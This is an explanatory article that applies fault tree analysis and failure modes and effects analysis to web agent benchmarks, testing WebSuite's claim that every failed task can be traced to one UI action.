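# Fault tree analysis of web agent failures: can a failed task be traced to a single action?

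## Web agents and the claim that every failed task traces to one action

A web agent is an AI system that operates a web browser to carry out a task described in ordinary language, such as booking a flight or ordering a laptop. Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the outcome, usually as a single pass or fail for each task. These scores are enough to rank agents but are little help to a developer who wants to fix one, because a failed order might come from a mistyped search, a click on the wrong product or a half-empty address form. In *WebSuite*, Li and Waldo (2024) proposed a benchmark designed so that an evaluator can assign any failed task to the failure of a particular action on the page. Reliability engineers have traced system failures to the failures of parts for more than half a century, and their methods require the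 parts to meet certain conditions.

### How a web agent works

The agent works in a loop. It observes the current page, a language model chooses the next action, and the browser executes it, which produces the page the agent observes next. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical agent, which receives a screenshot and an accessibility tree at each turn. The tree is a structured list of the page's buttons, links, fields and text, which browsers also supply to screen readers for blind users. The agent then chooses from a short list of actions: click an element, fill a field, select an option from a list, scroll, go to an address, or go back. One such operation on the page's user interface is called a UI action.

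Suppose the agent has to order a particular laptop from an online shop. The order has four steps: search for the laptop, open the right result, add the item to the cart and fill in the shipping form. Opening a result takes a single click, but searching takes typing and then a click on the search icon, and the shipping form takes an entry in every field. The agent's trajectory is the full record of one run, including what it saw and did at each step.

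The agent works from a condensed version of that record. Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues (2026), in *cotomi Act*, built a browser agent at the Japanese company NEC and gave its model the current page and a history of the steps so far at each step. Keeping complete copies of old pages increases the input to about 57,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes) by step 20, so the group replaced them with short descriptions of what had changed from one step to the next. An early action can therefore affect a later one both by changing the page the model receives and by adding an entry to its history. For example, an agent that opens the wrong laptop in a list of results lands on the wrong product page, and its history shows that it has already opened a result.

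### What a pass/fail score leaves out

In 2024 Li and Waldo cited success rates of 14% for agents and 78% for people on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of popular kinds of website. That gap has since closed. Oyamada and colleagues report that an agent succeeded on 80.4% of the 179 tasks that the human testers had attempted, and on 75.7% of all 812. The top score is lower on WebArena-Pro, a newer benchmark of 300 tasks across 20 web applications. Codex running GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first place there in November 2026, at 62.3%. For computer use more generally, the product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 89.3% on the OSWorld 2.1 benchmark, but that score includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of tasks the model finished.

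The best agents still fail more than a third of the WebArena-Pro tasks, and the headline score doesn't show why. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem for computer-use agents, which operate a whole desktop as well as a browser. If the score depends only on the finished product, an agent that fails at the first subgoal gets the same zero as one that fails at the ninth. The researchers divided their own tasks into an average of 9.2 subgoals each and used a language model, which they had checked against human annotators, to judge which steps made progress.

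Models with similar pass rates can have different weaknesses. Among the models tested, Minimax M3 completed every feasible subgoal in 28.9% of tasks and Qwen 3.8 27B did so in 32.1%. Their keyboard actions made progress about equally often (78.2% and 79.3%), but only 39.0% of Minimax M3's clicks made progress, compared with 82.7% of Qwen's. For instance, Minimax M3 would try to close a window and miss the button. Improving clicks is an obvious place for Minimax M3's developers to start, but it would help Qwen much less.

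Some runs scored as failures did not fail. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. The evaluator had rejected a success in 10.7% of the runs, and the task was broken in 4.7%. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reports a similar gap on 165 WebArena tasks, where human review raised the success rate of agents using GPT 5.5 by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points, depending on the setup. A verdict therefore has to be correct before a failure can be traced to an action. Most trajectories contain some clumsy step, so anyone looking for the failed action in a wrongly scored run will probably blame a step that caused no failure.

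*Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (2025) argues that even schemes with a "partial success" grade score the task as a whole, so they do not show how a failure spreads through the intermediate steps. WebSuite was an early attempt to evaluate agents at a finer level than the whole task.

### How WebSuite assigns a failure to an action

Benchmarks before WebSuite tested either small operations in isolation, like clicking a specified link, or whole tasks, like buying a jacket that matches a given description. MiniWoB is an example of the first kind and WebShop of the second. Li and Waldo point out that clicking an item labeled "Next" on request differs from clicking it in the middle of a long task, where the agent has to work out for itself that it should. They therefore built tests of both kinds around one taxonomy, so that an evaluator can compare how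 an agent handles the same action alone and in context.

The taxonomy divides categories into actions, and actions into interactions, which are the specific forms an action takes on a page. The categories come from a framework that van Deursen and van Dijk devised to measure people's digital skills. For the interactions with basic controls, Li and Waldo drew on the component list of Material Design, a widely used toolkit for building web pages.

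| Category | Actions | Examples of interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Click an item; type information; select options | Link, icon button, slider; text field, date; checkbox |
| Navigational | Go to a URL; use a menu; go forward or back | Basic menu, nested menu |
| Informational | Find information; filter it; search; fill out a form; review information for correctness | Tooltip; sorting a data grid; selecting the right search result; basic form, complex form |

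The original framework also included strategic skills, but Li and Waldo left this category out because, they argue, strategy breaks down into actions of the other kinds. The levels are meant to guide repair. They suggest that an agent weak at operational actions needs a better mechanism for handling the controls on a page, and that one weak at informational actions needs a model that reasons better.

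The single-action tests each put a component on a page and give the agent a goal such as "Turn on do not disturb". Every component logs each use by the agent, and the evaluator checks either the log or what the agent submitted. Li and Waldo wrote tests for a core subset of the interactions, which did not include reviewing a form for correctness. In early trials, agents often failed to stop and clicked the same element dozens of times, so Li and Waldo set a time limit of 90 or 300 seconds and, in some tests, also ended the run after a fixed number of log entries. The tests therefore measure whether an agent can perform an action, not whether it knows when it has finished.

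To test whole tasks, Li and Waldo built a small shop with a search function, product pages and a checkout, and gave the agent two tasks there. In the first, the agent must add a MacBook Pro with the M3 Pro chip to the cart, with the most expensive option for every component. In the second, it must order a MacBook Pro with the M3 chip, without extras, for delivery to John Doe in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The second task is the four-step laptop order: search, open the right result, add the laptop to the cart, and fill in the shipping form.

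The shop has checkpoints, intermediate states at which the benchmark tests whether the agent is on course, and it stores them in the page addresses. The results page's address contains the search terms, and the checkout page's address contains the item in the cart with its chosen options. An evaluator can therefore tell the agent's relevant progress from the address alone. For each checkpoint, Li and Waldo wrote "golden logs", the entries that a fully correct run would produce there. The results page has only one such entry, a click on the correct product's link.

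A verifier counts the task as successful if the log shows a visit to the final page with the right cart and shipping address in its URL. If that visit is missing, the evaluator compares the agent's log with the golden logs, checkpoint by checkpoint, and attributes the failure to the mismatch. For example, if the laptop order stalls on the results page, the log has the expected entries for the search box and search icon but none for the click on the product link, so WebSuite attributes the failure to that click.

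Li and Waldo ran this procedure on natbot, a simple text-based agent from 2022, and SeeAct, an agent that also reads screenshots. They found that natbot's main weakness was complex forms and SeeAct's was links in search results. The log comparison did not show why SeeAct failed on those links, but by watching it, they saw that it was trying to click the larger box around the link instead of the link itself.

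### The claim and two admissions

The method rests on the general claim that any failure of a task "can be traced to failures at specific actions". Li and Waldo's abstract makes the stronger claim that any failure can be "attributed directly to a failure of a specific web action", which means one action rather than possibly several. A developer can accept that every failed run contains some faulty actions and still doubt that a single one is to blame.

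They argue briefly that the agent outputs an action at every screen, that each action can lead toward the goal or away from it, and that the actions therefore carry information about where the agent is weak. This makes it plausible that a failed run went off course at some action, but it does not establish that the run did so only once, or that the fault lay in carrying out the action rather than in something earlier.

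Li and Waldo also concede that their interactions are not mutually exclusive. Filling a form may involve typing into several text fields, and filtering a table may involve both a menu and a selection list, so an agent that cannot use selection lists will also fail to filter a table that requires one. In the shopping tasks, SeeAct reached a results page 13 times and never opened the right product. Li and Waldo's results count all 13 failures twice, as failed clicks on a link (an operational action) and as failures to select a search result (an informational action). Under their taxonomy, the two labels imply different repairs, and only direct observation of the agent showed that the operational label was the better one.

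Li and Waldo also admit a problem with forms. Suppose the agent in the laptop order types the customer's name into a shipping form with five fields and then submits it. A comparison with golden logs for each field finds four missing entries and reports four failed typing actions, although the agent typed correctly the one time it tried. Li and Waldo found such patterns "very noisy", so they let the evaluator override the label at a checkpoint and declare that the page calls for one interaction, filling a form. The override gives a more sensible answer, but it also means that the same trajectory contains four failures or one, of different kinds, depending on how the evaluator set up the checkpoint.

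### A task as a chain

The claim treats a task as a chain. The laptop order fails if the agent fails to search, open the right result, add the item to the cart or complete the form. When a steel chain drops its load, we can safely infer that a link broke, because the links are separate objects, a break in one is not a break in its neighbor, and nothing else holds up the load. The same inference would work for a web task if its steps met the same conditions.

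Even the number of actions depends partly on design. Oyamada and colleagues found that an agent scrolling by pixels could need tens of actions to reach an element, and they replaced these with a single action that scrolls straight to it. Wang and colleagues note that the software they used accepts several actions in one step. Failing to reach the bottom of the same page in the same task could therefore count as one failed action or thirty.

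It is also unclear how to count a step that fails because of an earlier one. If the agent opens the wrong laptop, adds it to the cart and fills in the address correctly, it has made only one wrong action, but both the cart and the order are wrong. Kerboua and colleagues arrange the criteria for each task in a dependency graph and count a criterion as failed if it depends on one that failed. This is reasonable for measuring how much of a task an agent completed, but the number of failed criteria then doesn't show how many errors the agent made.

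*Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (2026) attributes web agent failures to compounded failures at several stages, including observing the page and executing the action, rather than to any single cause. If that is right, some of the causes of a failed task are not UI actions.

Reliability engineering has two established methods for questions of this kind. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from one undesired outcome, the top event (here "the task fails"), and works backward to its possible causes, stopping at basic events, which are causes not broken down further. Logical gates connect these causes, with an OR gate where any one is enough and an AND gate where several must occur together. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) runs in the opposite direction, as the analyst lists the parts of a system and the ways each can fail, then works out how each failure would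 affect the system.

WebSuite's claim can be drawn as a fault tree with a single OR gate and UI actions as the basic events. Its taxonomy can also serve as the parts list for an FMEA in which each part has just one failure mode, the absence of the expected log entry.

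## What fault trees and FMEA require of a breakdown into causes

A fault tree with a single OR gate is easy to draw, but engineers have rules for deciding whether such a tree is sound. The rules come from a course that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began in 1975. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) turned the course material into a manual, and *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) updated it for NASA. Early in the Apollo project, an estimate of the chance of mission success was unacceptably low, and NASA relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

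### The top event and the limits of the tree

The analyst starts by defining the top event. Vesely and colleagues want a statement of what the fault is and when it occurs, even if it is wordy. For the laptop order, "the task fails" is too vague, but "the run ends and the agent has not submitted an order for the specified laptop, to be sent to the specified address" is usable. This covers both a run that stalls at the search box and a run that buys the wrong computer. An analyst who worried mainly about unwanted purchases would choose a different top event and get a different tree.

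The tree also needs two boundaries. The external boundary separates the system from its surroundings, and for a web agent the analyst has to decide whether the shop's software is inside it. The limit of resolution is the level of detail at which the analysis stops. Stamatelatos and colleagues have seen more trees go too deep than stop too soon. They point out that a valve has over a hundred parts and that there are hardly any failure data at that level. They advise stopping where there are data, as long as the tree still shows which parts depend on one another.

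A basic event is a cause at which the analyst chose to stop. Vesely and colleagues illustrate this with a fuel system in which "valve unable to open" explains the failure of the subsystem, is one way the valve can fail, and is an effect of a failure in the device that moves the valve. Similarly, a click on the wrong search result explains why the results step failed, is one way a click can go wrong, and may be the effect of a misread product name. WebSuite stops at the UI action, which is a legitimate choice, but an analyst who went one level lower would name a different cause for the same run.

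### Building the tree for the laptop order

An AND gate suits a system with backups. One of the handbook's examples is a plant that loses its onsite direct-current power only if two diesel generators and a battery all fail.

At every gate the analyst looks for the immediate, necessary and sufficient causes of the event above, moving down one step at a time. Vesely and colleagues call this the "Think Small" rule. Suppose a signal passes through several components and the last one, D, produces no output. Either D received an input and produced nothing, or D received no input. An analyst who jumps to "no input to D" overlooks that D itself may be broken.

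The same questions, asked backward from the failed order, give the following tree:

| Event | What happens | Immediate causes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The run ends with no correct order submitted | F or G1 |
| F | The agent reaches the checkout with the right laptop but never submits that order with the right address | Basic event |
| G1 | The agent never reaches the checkout with the right laptop | C or G2 |
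| C | The agent opens the right product page but never takes the laptop to the checkout | Basic event |
| G2 | The agent never opens the right product page | R or G3 |
| R | The agent gets a results page that lists the right laptop but never opens it | Basic event |
| G3 | The agent never gets a results page that lists the right laptop | S or W |
| S | The agent never submits suitable search terms | Basic event |
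| W | The agent submits suitable terms, but the shop never lists the laptop | Basic event |

Every gate here is an OR gate, so in Boolean notation, where a plus sign means "or", T = F + C + R + S + W. W is a fault of the shop, not of any action. A fuller tree would also separate agent faults from shop faults at the other steps, since a product link, for example, can be broken.

Exactly one of the five basic events occurs in any failed run, because each describes a stage that the agent reached correctly but did not complete correctly, and a run can have only one such stage. This supports a weak form of WebSuite's claim, since an analyst can always name the stage at which correct progress ended. But the result follows from how the events are worded. If an agent opened the wrong laptop and then mistyped the address, it made two mistakes, but the run would count under R alone because F requires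 the right laptop at the checkout.

### "One action caused it" means a cut set with one member

Vesely and colleagues define a minimal cut set as a smallest combination of component failures that will cause the top event if they all occur. If the top event is T = A + B·C, where the plus means "or" and the dot means "and", the two minimal cut sets are A alone and B with C. Saying that a single failure can bring down the system means that the tree has a minimal cut set with one member.

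The tree for the laptop order has five of these, but its basic events are stages, and a stage can contain several actions. Event R is worth breaking down further. An agent that never opens the right result has either opened no result at all (N) or first opened a wrong one (M) and then never gone back to open the right one (K). Therefore R = N + M·K, and the whole tree becomes

T = F + C + S + W + N + M·K.

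SeeAct, the agent that kept clicking the box around the link, is an example of N. The cut set for its failure at this stage has one member, a UI action, so "the click failed" is a complete answer. An agent that opens the wrong laptop and carries on has failed through M and K together, and preventing either one would have kept the order correct. Blaming only the click leaves out half of the cut set. That half is hard to find in a log because it is something the agent could have done at any later step but never did.

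Vesely and colleagues write that causality never passes through an OR gate. Each input must be a more specific version of the output, as "valve closed through human error" is of "valve closed". "Opens a wrong result" therefore should not be attached directly to the top event, "no correct order submitted", with an OR gate, because an agent can open a wrong result, go back and order the right laptop. Vesely and colleagues treat a true cause under an OR gate as a sign that an AND gate is missing, and here the missing input is K.

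Whether K belongs in the tree depends on the agent. Under the handbook's No Miracles rule, if a component's normal working would pass a fault along, the analyst must assume that the component works normally. If the agent is on the wrong product page, the "Add to cart" button will put the wrong laptop in the cart, and the analyst may not assume that a misclick will prevent this. If a component's normal working would stop the fault, the tree must include that component's failure. The tree for an agent that normally checks the product name before buying therefore needs an AND gate, because the check must also fail. If the agent never checks anything, the wrong click is enough by itself. Two agents with identical trajectories can therefore need different trees.

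Tree construction treats every system as nonrepairable, meaning a fault persists once it occurs. Web agents can often undo their mistakes, so the events above contain the word "never". A wrong click that the agent later corrects therefore doesn't count as a fault at this level.

The agent's loop creates another difficulty, because an earlier click can produce a wrong page, which then leads to another wrong click. Stamatelatos and colleagues discuss two systems that send signals to each other, where a carelessly built tree would list the first system's failure as a cause of itself. They cut the loop by counting only the second system's internal failures when they explain the first. For an agent, this would remove the path by which an early error causes later ones. Numbering the events is better, so that the page at step 6 depends on the click at step 5, although the tree then grows with every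 step. Where the order of failures matters, analysts can use a PRIORITY AND gate or dynamic fault trees, an extension of the method.

### Primary, secondary and command faults

A component can contribute to an accident without breaking. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely et al.) gives an example from the American Civil War, in which General Beauregard sent an officer a message and then two amended versions, each with a different rider. All three riders arrived, but in the wrong order, and this hurt the progress of the battle. Each rider had done his job, so the handbook calls the event a fault. It reserves the word "failure" for a component that does not do its job.

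Fault tree analysts sort a component's faults into three categories. A primary fault is a failure under conditions the component is qualified for, such as a pressure tank bursting below its rated pressure because of a bad weld. A secondary fault is a failure under conditions beyond the component's design, such as a pressure above the tank's rating. A command fault occurs when a component operates properly but at the wrong time or in the wrong place, because something upstream misdirected it.

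If an agent misses the "Add to cart" button on an ordinary product page, the fault is primary. If the agent reads only text and the button is an unlabeled picture, the fault is arguably secondary, though it is harder to say which pages a click is rated for than to read the rating on a tank. If the agent clicks the button accurately but is on the wrong product page, it is a command fault, and improving the agent's clicking would not help.

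In that last case, the click one step earlier, on the search result, may be a command fault too. If the language model chose the wrong laptop because it misread a name, and the browser then clicked exactly where the model directed it, every click in the run worked and the first failure was the model's choice. SeeAct's misses were different, since it was aiming at the right product and hit the wrong part of the page. WebSuite's log comparison gives both agents the same label, a failed click on a link.

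Vesely and colleagues place an OR gate under any component fault and look for all three kinds of cause. A taxonomy that only lists actions leaves the gate's third input empty.

### A fault tree does not list every cause

A fault tree covers only one top event and only some of the faults that could lead to it, so it is not a complete inventory of the ways a system can fail. Vesely and colleagues write that the listed faults are "not exhaustive" and cover only those the analyst judges most credible. Stamatelatos and colleagues say nearly the same, but write "realistic" instead of "credible". The analyst can also leave a cause undeveloped, marking it with a diamond, because it matters little or because information is lacking.

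For a fault tree to be complete, the inputs to each gate must together be necessary and sufficient for the output, given the boundaries of the analysis. "Input but no output" and "no input" meet this requirement because there is no third possibility. Such a pair can cover every case without explaining any of them. Event F covers every way of spoiling an order at the checkout without identifying any of them. A benchmark can therefore assign any failure to a stage, but to assign any failure to an action, it also needs an argument that only actions can go wrong within the stage.

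The causes left outside the boundary become more important as the system improves. Vesely and colleagues imagine an analyst who includes events with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 and ignores those of about 1 in 10,000. Engineers then duplicate the parts inside the boundary, which cuts the calculated failure probability to 1 in a million. The ignored events still have a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so the system is about a hundred times more likely to fail than the analyst calculated. Web benchmarks have a milder version of this problem. Broken tasks caused some of the failures in Qian's audit, and their share will rise as agents make fewer mistakes, unless someone repairs the tasks.

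Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to leave out errors of commission, in which a person takes an unforeseen action instead of omitting an expected one, because the possible actions are almost unlimited. A web agent has the same freedom, as it can click any link on a page. WebSuite's golden logs avoid the problem by recording only the omission of the expected click. This makes the list of failures finite, but it discards what the agent did instead, which a developer often needs to know.

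### Where independence matters

The logic of a fault tree does not require the basic events to be independent, contrary to another common belief. Events are independent if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of another. If M and K together are enough to ruin the order, they are enough whether or not M makes K more likely. Vesely and colleagues state that the component failures on a tree do not have to be independent.

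The assumption enters when someone multiplies probabilities. For two events joined by an AND gate, the general formula is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A has occurred. Only if the events are independent can the analyst replace P(B | A) with P(B), the probability of B measured separately.

Suppose that an agent opens the product page for the wrong laptop in 10% of its runs. In a separate test, evaluators place it on a wrong product page, and it fails to go back 20% of the time. Multiplying the two figures predicts that the two errors together will ruin 2% of orders. But in a real run, the agent is on the wrong page because it mistook the wrong laptop for the right one, and it will probably make the same mistake when it reads the page. If it fails to go back in 90% of these cases, the two errors ruin 9% of orders. The cut set is the same in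 both calculations, but the first underestimates its probability.

The handbook's remedy is first to reword the event. Where one failure changes the conditions for the next, the second input to the AND gate should read "input B given the occurrence of A". Stamatelatos and colleagues apply this to a leak of hydrazine, a rocket fuel, using three events: a leak occurs, it is large enough to explode given that it has occurred, and it explodes given a leak of that size. K already has this form, since going back makes sense only after a wrong turn.

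Dependence between causes matters less at an OR gate. The probability that A or B occurs is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), so P(A) + P(B) is never too low, even if A and B are dependent. A run of the laptop order can fail at only one of the five stages, so the probabilities of failing at each stage add up exactly to the total probability of failure. However, these probabilities must be the frequencies with which whole runs end at each stage. Testing the shipping form alone measures how often the agent fails at the form in good conditions, but not how often a run reaches the form or in what state.

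### Common causes and cascades

Dependence between failures arises in two main ways, which call for different repairs. Stamatelatos and colleagues define common-cause failures as two or more component failures that occur at the same time, or within a short interval, because of a shared cause. One example in the 1981 handbook is an operator who miscalibrates all the sensors in a plant. A cascading failure is one that causes a later failure or makes it more likely. Vesely and colleagues describe this mechanism, though not as a formal category, when they note that an overheating resistor may change the failure probability of a nearby transistor.

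Shared causes can make a system with backups much more likely to fail. In a worked example from the NASA handbook, three components each fail with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the system fails only if all three do. If the failures are independent, the probability of system failure is 1 in a billion. If 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three components, that probability rises to 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher.

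Vesely and colleagues find the cut sets at risk from a shared cause by listing categories such as manufacturer, location and maintenance, and flagging every minimal cut set whose members all share an entry in one of them. If one language model chooses every action a web agent takes and performs every check, this procedure flags every minimal cut set made up of the agent's own errors, because those errors share a "manufacturer". An AND gate between the agent's mistake and its failure to notice the mistake may therefore provide very little protection, even though the tree requires both to occur.

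In the laptop order, a common cause would be the agent misreading "M3" in its instructions as "M3 Pro". It then searches for the wrong laptop, selects the wrong result and sees nothing wrong in the cart. Correcting the search terms alone would not save this run, because the misreading would still affect the later choices. A cascade could begin with a slip, where the agent understands the order but opens the neighboring product by accident. Its history now records that it opened the requested laptop, and when it later reviews the cart, it relies on that entry and overlooks the wrong name. The review is a failure in its own right, but the slip made it more likely, and correcting the slip would probably have prevented it.

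Adding the wrong laptop to the cart, which happens between these two errors, is only a command fault. The two runs may have similar trajectories, with several wrong entries in a row. The wording of the NASA handbook does not help to separate them, because the handbook also describes a common cause as something that lets one failure trigger others.

### FMEA works upward from single failures

The current international standard for FMEA, IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), distinguishes a failure's local effects from its effects on the whole system. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), also known as MIL-STD-1629A and since withdrawn, required analysts to document all probable failures within stated ground rules, determine how each affects the system, identify single points of failure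 and rank every failure by severity.

The result is a worksheet with a row for each failure mode, which is a particular way for an item to fail. Many companies also rate how often the failure occurs and how easily someone would detect it in time. They usually score severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores to set priorities. The worksheet below covers one item, "open the right search result", with ratings in words for illustration:

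| Failure mode | Possible cause | Local effect | Effect on the order | Severity | Occurrence | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent opens another laptop | Misread product name | Wrong product page | Wrong laptop bought, unless the agent goes back | High | Needs a count from full runs | Moderate: page and cart show the name |
| Agent clicks beside the link | Aims at the box around the link | Page does not change | No order | Medium | High for SeeAct | Easy: nothing happens after the click |
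| Agent clicks no result | Keeps scrolling or searching | Run stays on the results page | No order | Medium | Needs a count from full runs | Easy: time runs out |

WebSuite's log comparison finds the same missing click in all three rows. The worksheet separates the rows by cause and shows that the first is worse for the customer, who may receive the wrong computer.

Each row assumes that everything else works, so the search has succeeded and nothing later goes wrong or corrects the error. The words "unless the agent goes back" do not quite fit the format because they refer to a second event. When an effect is uncertain in this way, Vesely and colleagues advise assuming that the failure is critical, which here means dropping those words.

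In their main example, two amplifiers work in parallel, and each fails with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The crudest approach, "parts count", assumes that the failure of any part brings down the system, which gives a failure probability of 2 in 1,000. Treating a web task as a chain makes the same assumption. In an FMEA, the analyst also looks at how the amplifiers fail. In 90% of failures, an amplifier fails "open", which is harmless as long as the other one works. The analyst counts only the remaining 10% as critical, so the estimate falls to 2 in 10,000.

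If both amplifiers fail open, the system fails, but no row of the FMEA lists that event, because each row covers one amplifier and marks its failure harmless. An FMEA would miss the cut set of M and K in the same way if an analyst rated a wrong click harmless because the agent can go back, and a failure to go back harmless because it matters only after a wrong click.

Engineers have tried to extend the worksheet to combinations of failures. One extension, the double failure matrix, pairs every failure mode with every other. Vesely and colleagues consider it feasible only for fairly simple systems, and they call identifying all combinations "truly Herculean". Another variant, fault hazard analysis, adds a column for any upstream component that could command the fault. In the worksheet above, the first row's entry in that column would be the language model's reading of the product names.

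Stamatelatos and colleagues warn against building a fault tree by joining the rows of an FMEA, which for a web agent would mean completing an FMEA for every UI action and combining the results. The rows come from a list of parts, so nothing guarantees that together they are necessary and sufficient for the top event, and they do not show how one cause relates to another. An FMEA can serve as a check on a finished tree. WebSuite's tests of single actions could serve as a similar check by showing which failure modes an agent is prone to, but a developer would still have to work down from the failed order to learn which of them, alone or together, had caused the failure.

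## Whether UI actions cover all the ways a task can fail

WebSuite's claim about single actions holds only if its list of UI actions is complete, meaning that every failed run involves the failure of some listed action. The entries also must not overlap, or one failure will count twice. Li and Waldo concede that the entries do overlap. They argue for completeness only briefly, when explaining why they dropped "strategic skills" from the framework they adapted.

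### The argument for leaving out strategy

Their argument that strategy breaks down into the other actions is stronger than it first looks. An agent can change a website only by acting on it, so two agents that take the same actions on the same pages will get the same result, whatever they were planning. So if one run fails and another succeeds on the same site, they must differ in at least one action, or one must have stopped sooner. If stopping counts as an action, every failure appears somewhere in the sequence of actions, and a separate category for strategy looks redundant.

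This shows that a failed run always differs from a successful one in what the agent did. It does not show that the agent performed the differing action badly, although a developer will read the label "failed click" that way. Similarly, a lost chess game consists of moves, but sorting them into pawn moves and knight moves won't explain the loss. The argument also holds only if "stop" is on the list of actions, and WebSuite's taxonomy doesn't include it.

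### Failures in which every action works

In each of these versions of the laptop order, the agent performs every action it attempts correctly:

| Failure | What the agent does | What WebSuite's log comparison finds |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Adds the laptop to the cart and reports that it has finished | No entries for the shipping form |
| Omitting a step | Fills in four of the five address fields and submits | One missing typing entry |
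| Misreading the goal | Reads "M3" as "M3 Pro" and opens that laptop | No click on the correct product link |
| Looping | Keeps clicking an "Add to cart" button that the shop has disabled | No entries after the product page |

All four kinds of failure occur in practice. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. It put the right cereal in the cart but stopped without buying it. Natbot, one of WebSuite's own agents, had to filter a table for orders from the USA, but it misread the goal and filtered for customers' names containing "USA". The controls worked, and Li and Waldo suggested a model with stronger reasoning as one remedy.

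*Prune4Web* (2025) describes a 25-step loop on the film site Rotten Tomatoes that began with a flawed plan for finding the most popular TV shows. It concludes that such a plan fails even if the agent executes every step precisely.

Adding "finish" to the list of actions would let the taxonomy classify early stopping as a wrong action, but it wouldn't explain why the agent stopped. The agent could have forgotten the purchase or believed it had already made it. Omissions are harder to add because an omitted action has no step in the trajectory. A misread goal can affect every later choice, so assigning the failure to the first wrong click hides the cause that the wrong clicks share.

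### A longer list of components

WebSuite's taxonomy might have gaps only because it is short, with 42 interactions. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has a much longer list of 97 types of page component in 14 families, from buttons and date pickers to text editors. It includes 30 tasks for each type, for a total of 2,910. A language model drafted the specifications, a coding agent built the pages, and a person completed every task twice to confirm that it was possible.

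In one task, the page shows three similar tables, and the agent must filter only the one labeled "Invoices" and then click that table's "Apply" button. A program checks the final state of the page, so the agent fails if it selects the right filters but doesn't apply them. In the recordings, humans averaged 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds per task, and agents had up to 20 steps.

Guan and colleagues tested most models with four interfaces, meaning four combinations of what the agent sees and how it acts:

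- With the accessibility tree, the agent receives the tree and a screenshot, and it acts by naming an element.
- With numbered marks, it receives a screenshot with a number on each element, and it acts by giving the number.
- With pixels only, it receives a plain screenshot and has to give coordinates.
- With Browser-Use, a separate software library, it also receives the page's underlying structure, and it can take up to four actions per step.

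The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model passed:

| Model | Accessibility tree | Numbered marks | Pixels only | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 87.1 | 85.4 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7 | 73.5 | 63.3 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1 | 78.5 | 48.9 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 74.7 | 77.1 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0 | 54.4 | 50.5 | 78.8 |
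| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | – | – | 12.6 | – |

A detailed breakdown by component does reveal weaknesses that a whole-task score hides. Agents other than UI-TARS passed 91.6% of tasks with buttons, tabs and other navigation controls but only 47.7% of those that involved dragging. People needed fewer than two steps on average to resize a table column, but agents managed it 24.4% of the time.

### The interface is part of the component

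GPT-5 mini passed 83.1% of the tasks when given the accessibility tree and 48.9% when given only pixels. The model, tasks and surrounding software were the same, so the finding "GPT-5 mini is weak at date pickers" is incomplete unless the interface is specified. In an FMEA of a web agent, the item that fails is therefore an action performed through a particular interface.

Which interface works better can depend on how cluttered the page is. GPT-5.4 did slightly better with pixels than with the accessibility tree. On pages with no clutter, it did 4.5 percentage points better with pixels, but on moderately cluttered pages it did 9.7 points better with the tree.

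Browser-Use had the highest overall pass rate for every model tested with it, but it averaged only 29.7% on dragging tasks, compared with 72.1% for the accessibility tree. Guan and colleagues explain that Browser-Use's commands act on the page's structure and cannot reproduce a real drag on components such as task boards. Labeling this failure "failed drag" correctly identifies the missing action, but a better model might not help because the agent has no working way to drag.

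Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, found a similar effect when they varied how an agent specifies its actions. When GPT-5 nano had to write out the action and its target, 34.0% of its actions were invalid, often because the element it named was not on the page. When it chose from a numbered list of possible actions, 2.0% were invalid, but it tended to choose arbitrarily when it was unsure.

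### Loops and leftovers

Guan and colleagues also classified 8,864 failed runs by five of the models, leaving out Browser-Use. A program gave each run one category based on evidence such as whether the agent had dragged anything, touched the right control or repeated the same coordinates. Separately, a language model labeled 2,752 failed runs by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite after reading their logs and screenshots.

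| Failure category | Program, five models (%) | Language model, one model's runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right slider or meter, wrong value | 20.2 | – |
| Opened menu, editor or selection lost before the agent finished | 19.9 | 15.0 |
| Change never applied or confirmed | 11.6 | 20.0 |
| Wrong target | 11.2 | 31.6 |
| Repetition without progress | 11.2 | 5.6 |
| Component's special procedure missing | 9.6 | 24.1 |
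| Drag failed | 4.3 | – |
| Wrong value through misunderstanding | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Other or unclear | 8.4 | 0.3 |

Even in tasks this short, several categories of failure come from something other than carrying out an action. An agent may omit a step, such as clicking "Apply", or may not know how to use a component, such as how to put a table cell into editing mode.

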